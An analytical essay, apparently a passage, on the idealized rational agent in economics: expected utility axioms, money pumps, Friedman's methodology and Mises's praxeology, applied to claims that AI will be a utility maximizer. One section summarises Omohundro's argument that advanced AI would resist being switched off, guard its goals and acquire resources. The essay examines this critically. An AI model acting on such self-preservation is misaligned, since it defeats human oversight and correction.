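# Idealized rational agents in economics and what their record says about arguments on AI agents

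## What is the idealized rational agent, and why is it applied to AI?

In economics, a rational agent is an idealized decision maker who has consistent preferences and always chooses the option it ranks highest. Economists use this agent, nicknamed *homo economicus*, to model consumers, firms and investors, though few would claim that real people fit the description. For about a century they have disputed whether a model so unlike real people can explain how people behave. The dispute now also matters for artificial intelligence, because some influential arguments about advanced AI rest on the expectation that machines will fit the model even though people don't.

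The central term, utility, has changed its meaning. For Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, utility was a quantity of pleasure and pain that one could in principle calculate. In the 1870s William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras made maximizing utility central to economic analysis. By the 1930s, according to Blume and Easley's *Rationality* (2007), economists generally recognized that they could derive the properties of consumer demand from a consumer's ranking of bundles of goods, without a measure of pleasure.

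### From preferences to expected utility

The modern theory therefore begins with preferences. A ≼ B means that the agent finds B at least as good as A, A ≺ B means that it strictly prefers B, and A ~ B means that it is indifferent. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If the agent only ranks outcomes that involve no chance, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 1, 2, 300.

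With uncertain outcomes the order alone is too little. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone setting out on a long walk when the chance of rain is 60%. If the walker takes an umbrella, they will stay dry but have something to carry, an outcome with utility 5. If they leave it at home, they will either get wet (utility 0) or walk dry and unencumbered (utility 10). The expected utility of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the walker should take the umbrella. Suppose the utilities are instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry without it. The ranking of the three outcomes is the same, but the expected utility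 of leaving the umbrella is now 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so the walker should leave it at home. The right choice therefore depends on the distances between the utilities as well as their ranking, which raises the question of how an observer could learn those distances.

The utilities used to predict a choice are measured from other choices among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a traveler who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then offer the traveler a lottery between those two cities and adjust the odds until it is exactly as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, the utility of Bangkok is 3/4. We can then use this measurement to predict a different choice. An even chance of Bangkok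 or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.375, and a 40% chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) has 0.4, so the traveler will pick the second lottery if their preferences fit the theory.

The number 3/4 summarizes which risks the traveler accepts, and nothing in the procedure measures a feeling. One person may be thrilled by Cardiff and another may consider it the best of several bad options, yet both can end up with the same three numbers, so utilities of this kind do not allow comparisons between people. Utility also differs from money. Daniel Bernoulli pointed out in 1738 that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of winning 20,000, while a pauper would be foolish to do so. A utility function can also represent unselfish preferences, such as preferring to give money to charity rather than spend it on dinners.

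### The four axioms

So far the weighted average is only a proposal. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied a foundation for it by starting from conditions on preferences alone. In what follows, {pA, (1−p)B} stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The expected utility axioms are these:

- *Completeness.* For any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both). The agent can compare every option with every other.
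- *Transitivity.* If A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C. Preferences do not run in circles.
- *Continuity.* If A ≼ B ≼ C, there is a probability p such that {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. No outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability.
- *Independence.* For any C and any p with 0 < p ≤ 1, A ≼ B if and only if {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}. Mixing the same third prospect into both options in the same proportion leaves their ranking alone.

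Each of the four axioms can be disputed, even as a requirement on an ideal reasoner. One may doubt completeness because it requires an agent to be able to rank "two more people learn to read" against "two more people live to sixty". Continuity looks wrong to people who say they would never risk their lives for $10, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the same people will cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais constructed lotteries on which many people violate independence and see nothing wrong in doing so.

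Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and unit. If we give Amsterdam a utility of 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must get 4. The proof requires that any two lotteries be available as prizes in a further lottery, and that the agent have preferences over all of these lotteries.

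This result concerns only the pattern of an agent's preferences. It does not imply that the agent computes averages or stores a table of utilities. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have stressed that being able to represent an agent with a probability function and a utility function does not mean the agent has them. One can also represent the same agent as having incoherent beliefs and failing to maximize expected utility. Choosing between the two representations takes further evidence or argument.

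The 1944 theorem also takes the probabilities as given, as they are on a roulette wheel. In a horse race, people disagree about the odds and nobody can look them up. The statistician Leonard Savage addressed such cases in 1954. He started from the idea that a person who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. He then set out axioms for preferences among *acts*, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to possible states of the world. He showed that anyone who satisfies these axioms behaves as if guided by a utility function and a single probability function, which represents the agent's personal degrees of belief. The result requires a very broad notion of an act. Savage's agent must, for instance, have preferences about an act that produces total bliss in every state of the world, including the states in which a meteor has wiped out humanity.

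Expected utility is only one of several theories of rational choice, and large parts of economics rely on weaker assumptions. Blume and Easley note that general equilibrium theory, the study of how all the markets in an economy clear together, does not need to assume completeness or transitivity.

### A money pump

The most common argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences certainly worse off, even though the agent finds each trade acceptable.

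Suppose a traveler prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She has a ticket to Amsterdam and $300 in cash, and she will pay $10 for any exchange she considers an improvement. A dealer offers her a Bangkok ticket for her Amsterdam ticket plus $10, then a Cardiff ticket for the Bangkok ticket plus $10, then an Amsterdam ticket for the Cardiff ticket plus $10. She accepts all three offers and ends up with her original ticket and $270. After ten such rounds she has the ticket and no money, although she agreed to every exchange. The dealer can still take her money if only one of her preferences is strict, since he can make the other two exchanges free and charge for the last.

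The argument assumes that the traveler acts on each preference as it comes up and does not revise any of them after losing money on the first round of exchanges. A traveler who foresaw the whole series might decline the first exchange. Philosophers who defend the argument have examined such ways of avoiding the loss in detail. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) has a chapter each on completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, and another arguing against "resolute choice", the policy of settling on a plan at the outset and sticking to it.

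Even if every version of the argument succeeds, it only gives people a reason to have consistent preferences and is no evidence that anyone has them. Blume and Easley complain that many undergraduate textbooks blur this point by using the money pump to justify transitivity and then treating transitivity as a fact about shoppers. They read the argument as the question "you wouldn't fall into this trap, would you?" They do allow that a related question is factual, since market data can show whether traders with incoherent beliefs lose out in real financial markets.

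### Three uses of one model

As the complaint about textbooks suggests, people use the same mathematics for three different purposes, and evidence against one use may not count against the others.

One use is as a standard for good choice. Given the first set of utilities above, the walker who leaves the umbrella at home has made a mistake. If it turned out that nine walkers in ten make it, the standard would stand, and we would merely know that most walkers fall short of it. (Objections to a standard look different. They are cases such as Allais's lotteries, in which a violation seems sensible on reflection.)

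The model can also serve as a description of how agents deliberate. On this reading, the walker actually estimates the chance of rain, weighs the outcomes and compares the results. A psychologist who found that the walker just grabs whatever hangs by the door out of habit would have refuted the description. Hardly any economist defends it in its literal form. Blume and Easley attribute the idea that the mind runs a utility-maximizing algorithm to "the strawman regularly beaten up by rationality's critics". They think economists often assume something looser, close to everyday talk about beliefs and desires, in which an investor buys because she expects the price to rise and wants to be richer tomorrow.

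The third use is prediction. An "as if" claim holds that an agent behaves as a maximizer would, whatever process produces the behavior. The walker with the habit confirms the claim whenever the habit and the calculation agree. Only behavior can count against the claim, so it assumes the least of the three about what goes on inside an agent. It is also the most likely to fail when circumstances change, since a habit that matches maximization in rainy Cardiff may not do so in Cairo.

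### The claim about machines

Steve Omohundro brought the model into debates on AI with a talk in San Francisco in September 2007, when his company, Self-Aware Systems, was working on software able to modify itself. He explained the classical economic theory of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage and conceded that it describes people poorly, but predicted that it would fit AI systems far better (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*). He reasoned that a system capable of rewriting itself has an incentive to find and remove any inconsistency that could make it lose resources.

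Omohundro derived dangers from this forecast. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions from alteration, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless something explicitly counteracts these tendencies. His standard illustration is a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win. The machine wins no games once somebody switches it off, so a maximizer of that utility will act to prevent this, even though no programmer put in a wish to survive. The argument also applies to goals other than chess, because it relies only on maximization and a few facts about the world. If advanced systems turn out not to be maximizers of this sort, the argument lacks its first premise, though the dangers might still arise in some other way.

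In March 2008, Omohundro told a workshop in Memphis that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or else be open to exploitation, according to the transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). This claim about behavior goes beyond the 1944 theorem, because the part about exploitation comes from money-pump reasoning. He also predicted that such systems will come to store their utility function explicitly and guard it. No representation theorem can establish this second claim, because it is about what is inside the machine.

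Parkes and Wellman (2015), computer scientists at Harvard and the University of Michigan, used the same figure more cautiously in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*. They characterized AI research as an effort "to construct a synthetic homo economicus" and called the hoped-for result *machina economicus*. They were describing what researchers are trying to build, whereas Omohundro's claim is about what systems will become, whatever their builders intended. Parkes and Wellman reasoned that if the effort succeeds, or comes close enough, economists' theories about the design of markets and other rules of interaction may suit artificial agents better than they ever suited people.

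Parkes had a working example in internet advertising, where programs bid against each other under rules taken from economic theory. But in *The unintended consequences of rationality*, a Harvard SEAS interview about the article, he said he did not expect fully rational machines, because many problems are too hard for any computer to solve optimally. Researchers had by then essentially solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a restricted form of poker for two players, but only after decades of work. He thought perfect rationality would almost surely stay out of reach in most complex real-world settings, so *machina economicus* might need its own economics.

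Applying the model to AI is also difficult because economists mostly do not use it to forecast what one particular person will do next. Blume and Easley say its purpose is to explain the behavior of aggregates, such as the price that emerges from thousands of traders, and they want it judged by how well it does that. The argument about Omohundro's chess machine requires the model to hold for a single agent, in a situation that nobody has yet observed. Economists have long studied where their idealized agent predicts well, where it fails, and which reasons for trusting it hold up. Does that experience support the claim that advanced AI systems will behave like expected utility maximizers?

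## Can a theory with false assumptions be a good theory?

Economists who defend the use of false assumptions usually appeal to Milton Friedman. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, Friedman (1953) argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by its assumptions. Economists and philosophers have disputed both his argument and what he meant by it ever since.

Friedman had in mind a dispute over whether firms maximize profit in the way textbook theory describes. In that theory, a firm raises output until its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) equals its marginal revenue (the extra income from selling that unit). A furniture maker should produce another chair if it costs $40 to make and brings in $50, but not if it costs $60. In 1939 the Oxford economists Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen said they set prices by working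 out their average cost and adding a margin. In 1946 the American economist Richard Lester reported that manufacturers said they set employment by expected sales and paid little attention to wages. Fritz Machlup replied the same year that businessmen could weigh marginal cost and revenue without calculating them, just as a driver overtaking a truck judges speeds and distances without measuring them.

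Friedman thought that asking businessmen how they decide was about as useful as asking octogenarians why they have lived so long. He wanted evidence of what firms do. He credited Lester with citing some, on employment in Germany after a government plan of 1932 and in the United States after changes in the minimum wage, and complained that only one other participant had discussed it. He also thought Machlup came dangerously close to making the theory true by definition.

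### Friedman's argument

Friedman never set out his reasoning in steps. The philosopher of economics Hausman, in *Why look under the hood?*, extracted the core of it. With two further premises from the essay, the argument is this:

1. The goal of an empirical science is to predict phenomena that nobody has yet observed.
2. Economists build each theory to predict a particular class of phenomena. The theory of the firm is for predicting prices and output, and what managers think while setting them lies outside that class.
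3. Only evidence about that class of phenomena bears on whether the theory is any good.
4. Every theory misdescribes the world to some extent, and only its predictions can show whether the inaccuracies matter.
5. Therefore false assumptions are no reason to reject a theory. The reasons to reject it are failed predictions, or a rival that predicts better.

Friedman also made a stronger claim that does not follow from these premises: "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He meant that an important theory explains a lot with a little, so it must ignore most of the detail. But Mäki points out in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that if falsehood itself were a merit, economists could improve their theories by assuming that businessmen try to maximize their losses. Friedman also noted that unrealistic assumptions do not guarantee a significant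 theory.

The numbered argument applies only to theories that predict well. In 1953, Friedman argued that the theory of the firm did, because it had been applied countless times without being contradicted, but he conceded that this evidence was scattered and very hard to document. According to Picchio, in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg later objected that Friedman took the theory's predictive success for granted, when many critics complained about its assumptions because they were dissatisfied with its predictions.

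### A ball, a tree and a billiard player

The first of Friedman's three examples supporting the argument was the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body that starts from rest falls s = ½gt² feet in t seconds, where g is about 32. For a ball dropped from a roof 64 feet up, the formula gives 2 seconds, and the measured time will be close to that even though the air has a pressure of about 15 pounds per square inch. The ball falls as if in a vacuum, although a feather would not. The formula does worse for a ball dropped from an airplane at 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner there and the assumption of a vacuum is closer to the truth. It implies that after 10,000 feet the ball has been falling for 25 seconds and is moving at 800 feet per second, with its speed still rising, but air resistance stops the ball from accelerating well before it reaches the ground.

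We can't sort these cases by asking whether 15 is close to zero, because the body's shape and speed also matter. Friedman concluded that we find out where a formula works by trying it. The example supports that conclusion, but physicists also have a more general theory that includes air resistance, so they can estimate the error for a new object before dropping it. Economists who assume maximization seldom have an equivalent theory.

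Mäki found another gap in the analogy. The vacuum assumption removes a disturbance, the air, to isolate a real force. Its counterpart in economics would be the assumption that managers have no motives other than profit. The claim that managers pursue profit corresponds to gravity itself, so if that claim is wrong, economists can't excuse the error by saying that managers also have other motives.

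Friedman's example of the leaves does involve a false statement about the cause. He suggested that the leaves on a tree lie as if each one knew the relevant physics, could move at once to any free spot, and sought as much sunlight as it could get given the position of its neighbors. Leaves know no physics, but the hypothesis correctly implies that they are generally denser on the south side of a tree, and less so if something shades that side. So a false account of a cause can yield true predictions, which is what Friedman needed for his argument about managers who never calculate.

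The false account may still be worse than the true one, and Friedman thought it was. He preferred the explanation that sunlight makes leaves grow, because it belongs to a wider theory that has survived more tests. The two accounts also lead to different predictions in new conditions. If we turn a potted tree around, leaves that could move at once would rearrange themselves, whereas real leaves have to grow. Friedman admitted that he did not know how to define the circumstances in which his hypothesis would hold.

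Friedman used the example of an expert billiard player to bring his argument closer to business. The expert shoots as if he could measure every angle by eye, knew the equations of motion and solved them instantly. Friedman trusted this hypothesis because someone who could not somehow reach the same result would not be an expert. A writer for Evonomics called this reasoning circular. We can avoid the circularity by choosing the experts based on last year's matches and predicting their shots this year. But a player can win matches by being better than his opponents, and his shots may still fall well short of the best possible ones. The example also provides no evidence about beginners, or about a champion playing on an unfamiliar cloth. To apply it to firms, Friedman had to explain why firms should resemble champions, so he appealed to a kind of natural selection among them.

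### The F-twist

Paul Samuelson, Friedman's rival, replied in a discussion that the American Economic Association published in 1963. *Milton Friedman's Stance* (Hoover 2004) quotes his summary of the position he was attacking, which was that a theory is vindicated if some of its consequences are accurate enough to be useful, and that it doesn't matter that the theory or its assumptions are false. Samuelson called this the "F-twist".

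His objection is that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, because every statement implies itself. If a theory assumes that managers calculate marginal cost, that is also one of its predictions, and Lester's manufacturers apparently did no such thing. If all of a theory's consequences were true, its assumptions would be true as well. When only some are true, Samuelson recommended keeping those and discarding the rest. For example, we would keep the claim that leaves are denser on the sunny side and drop the claim that they know physics.

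According to *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning*, a series of blog posts, Friedman's theories have two parts, a model and a scope that states what the model is for, and only predictions within the scope count. What managers think is outside the scope of a theory of prices. Friedman's defenders can answer the logical objection this way, provided that the economist states the scope in advance, since otherwise anyone can rescue any theory by shrinking its scope after each failure.

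Friedman's essay also contains a reply to the proposal to keep only the true consequences. He considered replacing the hypothesis about leaves with a list of rules: if the tree stands alone in a level field, expect this density of leaves; if it stands on a northern slope in a forest, expect that one. The single sentence about maximizing sunlight sums up the list and also covers trees not on it. A theory that contains only the consequences already found to be true can't do this. Still, we need a reason to expect the sentence to hold for the unlisted trees, and past success with other trees may not be enough.

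### Different ways of being unrealistic

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who contributed to the same discussion, distinguished three senses in which an assumption can be "unrealistic". It may be incomplete, as when a theory of wheat prices leaves out the color of the traders' eyes. It may be false, or very unlikely given the evidence. Or it may describe a pure case that nothing real fits exactly, such as a firm that would lose every customer if it raised its price by a cent.

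Friedman ridiculed the demand for realism by pointing out that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the traders' eye color. This example shows only that all theories are incomplete. As Mäki puts it, no theory can contain the whole truth, but a theory can still contain nothing but the truth. We can leave out eye color without saying anything false about what managers try to achieve.

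The third sense offers Friedman a better defense. Hoyningen-Huene (2021), in *Revisiting Friedman’s “On the methodology of positive economics” (“F53”)*, counted 73 uses of "assumption" or "assumptions" in the essay, about half of them in quotation marks. He thinks Friedman had in mind something close to the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal types", which are deliberately pure concepts for analyzing messy cases. An economist can use the concept of a perfect competitor in this way without asserting that any firm is one. Friedman held that we may treat the same firm as a competitor for one problem and a monopolist for another, just as we may treat a chalk mark as a line or as a solid. If we read him this way, he is no longer claiming that falsehood is a virtue, and the question becomes the practical one of which cases are close enough to the pure one, and for which purposes.

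In 1981 the philosopher Alan Musgrave approached the problem by asking what economists are claiming when they make an assumption. He distinguished three kinds:

- A *negligibility assumption* means that some factor has too little effect to matter. Friedman predicted that we could work out how a permanent rise in the federal cigarette tax affects retail prices by treating the manufacturers as perfect competitors with an identical product. Brands exist, of course. The claim is that they make little difference to this result, and that may be true.
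- A *domain assumption* limits the cases to which a theory applies. A model in which buyers know as much about the goods as sellers do may suit wheat that inspectors have graded, but it does not apply to used cars.
- A *heuristic assumption* is a temporary simplification. Students first learn to calculate national income for an economy without a government or foreign trade, and add both later. Nobody expects the first calculation to match a real country.

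Friedman's paradox about unrealistic assumptions makes some sense for negligibility assumptions, because finding that something large can be ignored is a real discovery. The reverse holds for domain assumptions, because the less often they are true, the fewer cases the theory covers.

An assumption can also change from one kind to another while its wording stays the same. A case Friedman described can serve as an example. During the Second World War the government capped cigarette prices while, he presumed, costs rose. Perfect competitors would have produced fewer cigarettes at the capped price, but output increased substantially. He reasoned that each firm wanted to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand, and that the excess-profits tax shifted much of the cost of doing so to the government.

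The assumption that brands make no difference had now failed as a claim that their effect is negligible. An economist can respond that the model is only for markets in which no firm is protecting a brand. The assumption is then a domain assumption, and the model never applied to the wartime case. If nearly every maker of consumer goods turns out to protect a brand, the economist can retreat again and call the assumption a first step towards a better model. Each retreat may be reasonable, and Friedman was open about his own, writing that for this problem we cannot treat cigarette firms as perfect competitors. But each retreat also gives up predictions, which the economist should then stop counting in the model's favor.

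### Looking under the hood

Friedman added that economists would doubtless have recognized the wartime exception before the event. If so, they would presumably have relied on what they knew about the firms, including how much the firms cared about their brands. But that is knowledge about whether the assumptions fit, which should not count as evidence under premise 3.

Hausman attacks this premise with the example of a used car. A buyer wants a car that will be safe, economical and comfortable to drive. Someone who reasoned like Friedman would conclude that only a road test is relevant, since only driving reveals those qualities. Sensible buyers also look under the hood, because the road test covers only a few miles in one day's weather, and a worn belt is evidence about how the car will run later. We can therefore agree with Friedman that prediction is the only goal and still reject his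 conclusion that a theory's assumptions don't need inspecting. We inspect them because we don't already know how every prediction will turn out.

Friedman has a good reply. Examining a theory's assumptions helps only if we know which ones matter, and we learn that by testing predictions. For example, businessmen differ in their costs and eye color, and each is missing from some models. We learn that costs matter and eye color doesn't by checking which one improves our predictions. But after enough of these tests, examining the assumptions does give us evidence about untested cases, which is all that Hausman's argument requires.

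Friedman allowed for this in a less-read part of the essay. He accepted that the success of related hypotheses indirectly supports a new one, and that when a decisive test is not possible soon, we have to judge by the inadequate evidence we have. Mäki calls the essay an "F-mix" because it contains the ingredients of several incompatible positions. Anyone who cites it to show that evidence about assumptions never counts is relying on only some of its passages.

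Friedman's own research supports the same conclusion. In 1963 he and Anna Schwartz argued that changes in the quantity of money drive the business cycle. They imagined finding equally good statistics showing that the output of dressmakers' pins regularly peaked and bottomed out before the whole economy did. They said they would still not believe that pins drive the cycle, because pins are a trifling part of the economy and nobody can say how they would move the rest of it. Hoover takes this as a sign that Friedman was looking for true causes all along. At the least, Friedman did not treat a good statistical fit as sufficient.

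### A good record under the old policy

A few years later Friedman examined the assumptions behind a theory with a good record. In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips had shown that wages in Britain rose faster in years of low unemployment. Many economists took this pattern, the Phillips curve, to mean that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In his presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968, Friedman objected that workers care about what their wages will buy, so inflation would reduce unemployment only until people came to expect it.

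Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose unemployment is 5% whenever inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of inflation above that. For years inflation has varied unpredictably around 2%, and people expect 2%. Unemployment is then 4% in a year with 4% inflation, and 6% in a year with none. A statistician will find a formula that fits every year perfectly:

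unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

On this evidence, the government decides to hold inflation at 4% to keep unemployment at 4%. This works at first, but once people expect 4% inflation, unemployment goes back to 5%, and the formula is wrong from then on.

Picchio argues that Friedman could not have objected to the Phillips curve had he followed his own rule. The curve appeared to be predicting well, at least in the short run, and he was criticizing what it left out about workers' expectations. In Friedman's defense, he was offering a rival prediction, and the data settled the matter in his favor in the 1970s, when the United States had high inflation and high unemployment together. But he had good grounds for his prediction before those data existed, and he got them by thinking about how workers make decisions.

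In 1976 Robert Lucas, also at Chicago, generalized the point in what economists now call the Lucas critique. The large forecasting models of the time consisted of equations fitted to past data on spending, investment and wages, so they described how people behaved under past policies. But people's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships these equations describe. A model may therefore forecast well for years and still be wrong about what will happen if the government changes policy.

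Lucas's remedy was to build models from things that policy does not alter, such as preferences and technology, and to derive behavior from them by assuming that people optimize. This gave the rational agent a larger role in macroeconomics but made Friedman's defense of that agent harder to use. We can trust such a model under a new policy only if it is roughly right about what people want and expect. If people follow rules of thumb instead of optimizing, a new policy may change those rules too.

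### What an "as if" claim has to specify

The businessmen whom Hall and Hitch interviewed can illustrate how an "as if" claim may be exactly right and then fail. Suppose a firm makes a product for $10 a unit and always adds 25%, so it charges $12.50. Suppose also that its sales fall by about 5% for every 1% increase in price, a figure that economists call an elasticity of 5. With a constant unit cost c and a constant elasticity e, the price that maximizes profit is

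p = c × e/(e − 1)

Suppose a firm has a marginal cost of $10 and habitually adds a 25% markup, so it charges $12.50. If the elasticity of demand is 5, the price that maximizes profit is $10 × 5/4, which is also $12.50. The firm behaves exactly as if it were maximizing profit, and will go on doing so if its costs change, because the best markup stays at 25%. If a competitor then enters the market and the elasticity rises to 11, the best price falls to $10 × 11/10, or $11, but the firm still charges $12.50.

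An economist who had said only that the firm acts "as if" it maximized profit could explain away the result. The claim is testable only if the economist specifies which behavior it covers. It might cover prices but not what managers say in interviews or write in letters. In Friedman's legal example, a theory in which firms seek monopoly profits might correctly predict how an industry sets its prices but poorly predict whether prosecutors will find proof of a conspiracy.

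We also need to state where the claim applies, in terms we can check before we know the outcome. "Markets where the elasticity of demand is stable" is good enough, but "markets where firms behave competitively" is not if the only evidence of competitive behavior is that the prediction came true. Mäki distinguishes two uses of "as if". The phrase can mean that a real force acts as it would if nothing interfered, or that things happen as they would if an imaginary force existed. A manager who wants profit, among other things, has a reason to cut the price when the competitor arrives, while one who only follows the 25% rule does not, even though for years nobody could have told the two apart by their prices.

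Finally, anyone making the claim has to say how accurate it is supposed to be. The maximizing model predicts $11 for the firm with the habit, which is 12% too low. Friedman proposed two standards for judging whether such an error is too large: how well the best alternative theory does, and whether greater accuracy is worth what it takes to achieve. Here the alternative theory, that the firm adds 25% to its costs, is simpler and predicts the price exactly. Rival theories have to be just as definite, including behavioral ones, which are also accused of being "as if" models. Friedman complained that one critic of profit maximization claimed that firms have an "irresistible tendency" to price at average cost, but then allowed them to charge less when competition required it and more when they could.

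The claim that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximize expected utility needs the same details. A system's choices among lotteries might match a maximizer's to within a few percent in every test anyone has run. But resisting being switched off is a different behavior, in conditions those tests did not cover. To predict whether the system would resist, we would need evidence about what produces its choices.

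## What can be deduced from the bare fact that people act?

Friedman argued that a theory can be acceptable even if its assumptions are false. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises instead wanted economics to start from a proposition that nobody could coherently deny and deduce its laws from it. That proposition, now usually called the action axiom, is that people act, in the sense that they use means to attain ends. In *Human Action*, Mises (1949) called this program praxeology and compared its theorems to those of logic and mathematics. If he was right, economists need not excuse their assumptions or wait for successful predictions to justify their theories.

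Mises took the idea from a dispute of the 1880s. Carl Menger argued in 1883 that economics needs general theory, which nobody can derive from historical records. Gustav von Schmoller, who led the German Historical School and wanted economists to work from history and statistics, wrote a hostile review, and the *Methodenstreit* (dispute over method) lasted more than a decade. In 1932 Lionel Robbins of the London School of Economics gave English readers a milder version of Menger's position. He defined economics as the study of how people use scarce means that have alternative uses. He thought its main postulates, such as that people can rank their options, were so familiar from daily life that they needed no experimental proof.

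### What the axiom claims

Mises used "action" to mean purposeful behavior, as opposed to reflexes. In Part One of *Human Action*, he wrote that a person acts only if he is uneasy about something, can imagine a better state of affairs, and expects that his behavior can help bring it about. The behavior doesn't have to work. A peasant who wants a good harvest may spread fertilizer or light a candle to a saint, and both are actions because he believes they will help. Staying in bed when he could be plowing is also an action.

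By this definition every action is rational, so Mises thought the phrase "rational action" redundant. He meant far less by "rational" than expected utility theorists do. He saw nothing irrational in someone who prefers a to b, then b to c, and then c to a, because no two acts happen at the same moment and the person may have changed his mind in between. The traveler in the money pump therefore acted rationally in Mises's sense every time she traded. The action axiom does not imply that choices are transitive over time, let alone that they satisfy independence, so an agent can fit it without maximizing expected utility.

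Anyone who tries to persuade us that people never act is himself acting, because he is using an argument to pursue an end, our agreement. Mises put the axiom that people act alongside the laws of logic, which one also has to use in any attempt to refute them.

This argument refutes the claim that nobody ever acts, but not the weaker claim that much of what people do in shops and offices isn't action. Mises agreed that reflexes and the behavior of newborns aren't action, but he counted habits as action, arguing that a person who could change a routine and doesn't has chosen to keep it. Showing that a skeptic contradicts himself doesn't settle whether a given shopper could have done otherwise.

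Mises had two reasons for thinking that experience could neither confirm nor refute what follows from the axiom. First, many causes operate at once in human affairs, and he believed that nobody could vary one while holding the rest fixed, as a physicist does in a laboratory. Second, we need the concept of action before we can have any economic data. Without it, he wrote, we would see coins only as round plates of metal, and movements but no buying or selling. That is a good point about concepts, but it doesn't show that experience can't test the theorems. We also need the concept of a planet before we can record the position of Mars, but astronomers still had to observe Mars to find the shape of its orbit.

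### From action to diminishing marginal utility

The best-known theorem is the law of diminishing marginal utility, which holds that the more units of a good someone has, the less he values an additional one. Mises stated it in a few lines. His American follower Murray Rothbard worked it out at length in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market*, using the example of a man who owns six horses. The derivation below follows Rothbard's and marks each auxiliary assumption, meaning a further factual assumption needed to get a definite prediction from the theory.

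1. The man has several uses for a horse, such as leading a wagon and pleasure riding, and he ranks them. This comes from the axiom, since to act is to prefer one thing to another.
2. He has more uses than horses. *Auxiliary assumption: scarcity.* Rothbard replied that anything too plentiful to run short is a "condition of human welfare" and not a good. But only a look at the farm will tell us which of the two horses are.
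3. Any horse can do any of the jobs, and he does not care which one does. *Auxiliary assumption: interchangeable units.* If he thinks one horse better than the others, he has supplies of two different goods.
4. Each job takes exactly one horse. *Auxiliary assumption: separate uses.* Rothbard said he assumed this for simplicity.
5. He serves the most important uses first, so six horses cover uses 1 to 6. This follows from the ranking, given what he believes his horses can do.
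6. If he loses a horse, he gives up use 6, whichever horse it was. Suppose that Man o' War led the wagon, which matters more to him than pleasure riding, and that Seabiscuit was for riding. If Man o' War dies, the man puts Seabiscuit to the wagon and stops riding.
7. If he then loses another horse, he gives up use 5, which he ranks above use 6. *Auxiliary assumption: a stable ranking.* Owning fewer horses must not have changed his mind about what horses are for.

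So the fifth horse matters more to him than the sixth did. This is only a ranking, since no step in the argument lets us say how much more use 5 matters than use 6. Mises dismissed Daniel Bernoulli's proposal that an extra ducat is worth half as much to a man with 5,000 ducats as to a man with 2,500, calling it "merely fanciful".

Step 7 is in tension with Mises's remarks about the man who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. Mises refused there to combine choices made at different moments into a single scale, but step 7 requires the scale to stay the same while the stock changes. He meets this requirement by adding the words "other things being equal" to his definition of marginal utility.

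Step 4 can fail in ordinary life, as Mises knew. Suppose that 100 logs are enough for a cabin, which keeps off the rain better than a raincoat. Fewer logs are only enough for a berth that keeps a sleeper off the damp ground. A man with 95 logs would give up his raincoat for 5 more, but a man with 10 logs would not give it up even for 10 more. Logs seem to become more valuable as a man acquires more of them, whereas the law implies that they become less valuable. Mises answered that value depends on the services a person expects from the goods, so the example does not contradict the law. Rothbard answered similarly that the relevant unit is whatever quantity the person is deciding about, which may be one horse, a pair or the whole stable.

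Both answers save the theorem by letting the unit vary with the situation. An observer who wants to predict what the man will pay for five logs then has to find out that he is planning a cabin and how many logs a cabin takes, and neither fact follows from the proposition that people act.

Theorems about work need one more auxiliary assumption, the disutility of labor, which means that people prefer leisure to work, all else being equal. Without it we cannot deduce that a farmer will stop before he is exhausted, once he values an evening off more than another bushel. Mises admitted that this assumption is not a priori (knowable without experience). We can imagine a world in which nobody minds working, and we learn that ours is different by seeing people give up income for free time. He maintained that economists need experience only to decide which theorems are worth deriving. That is fair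 for the theorem "if people dislike work, then wages must compensate them for it", but we also need experience to know whether actual wages do so.

### Why believe the axiom?

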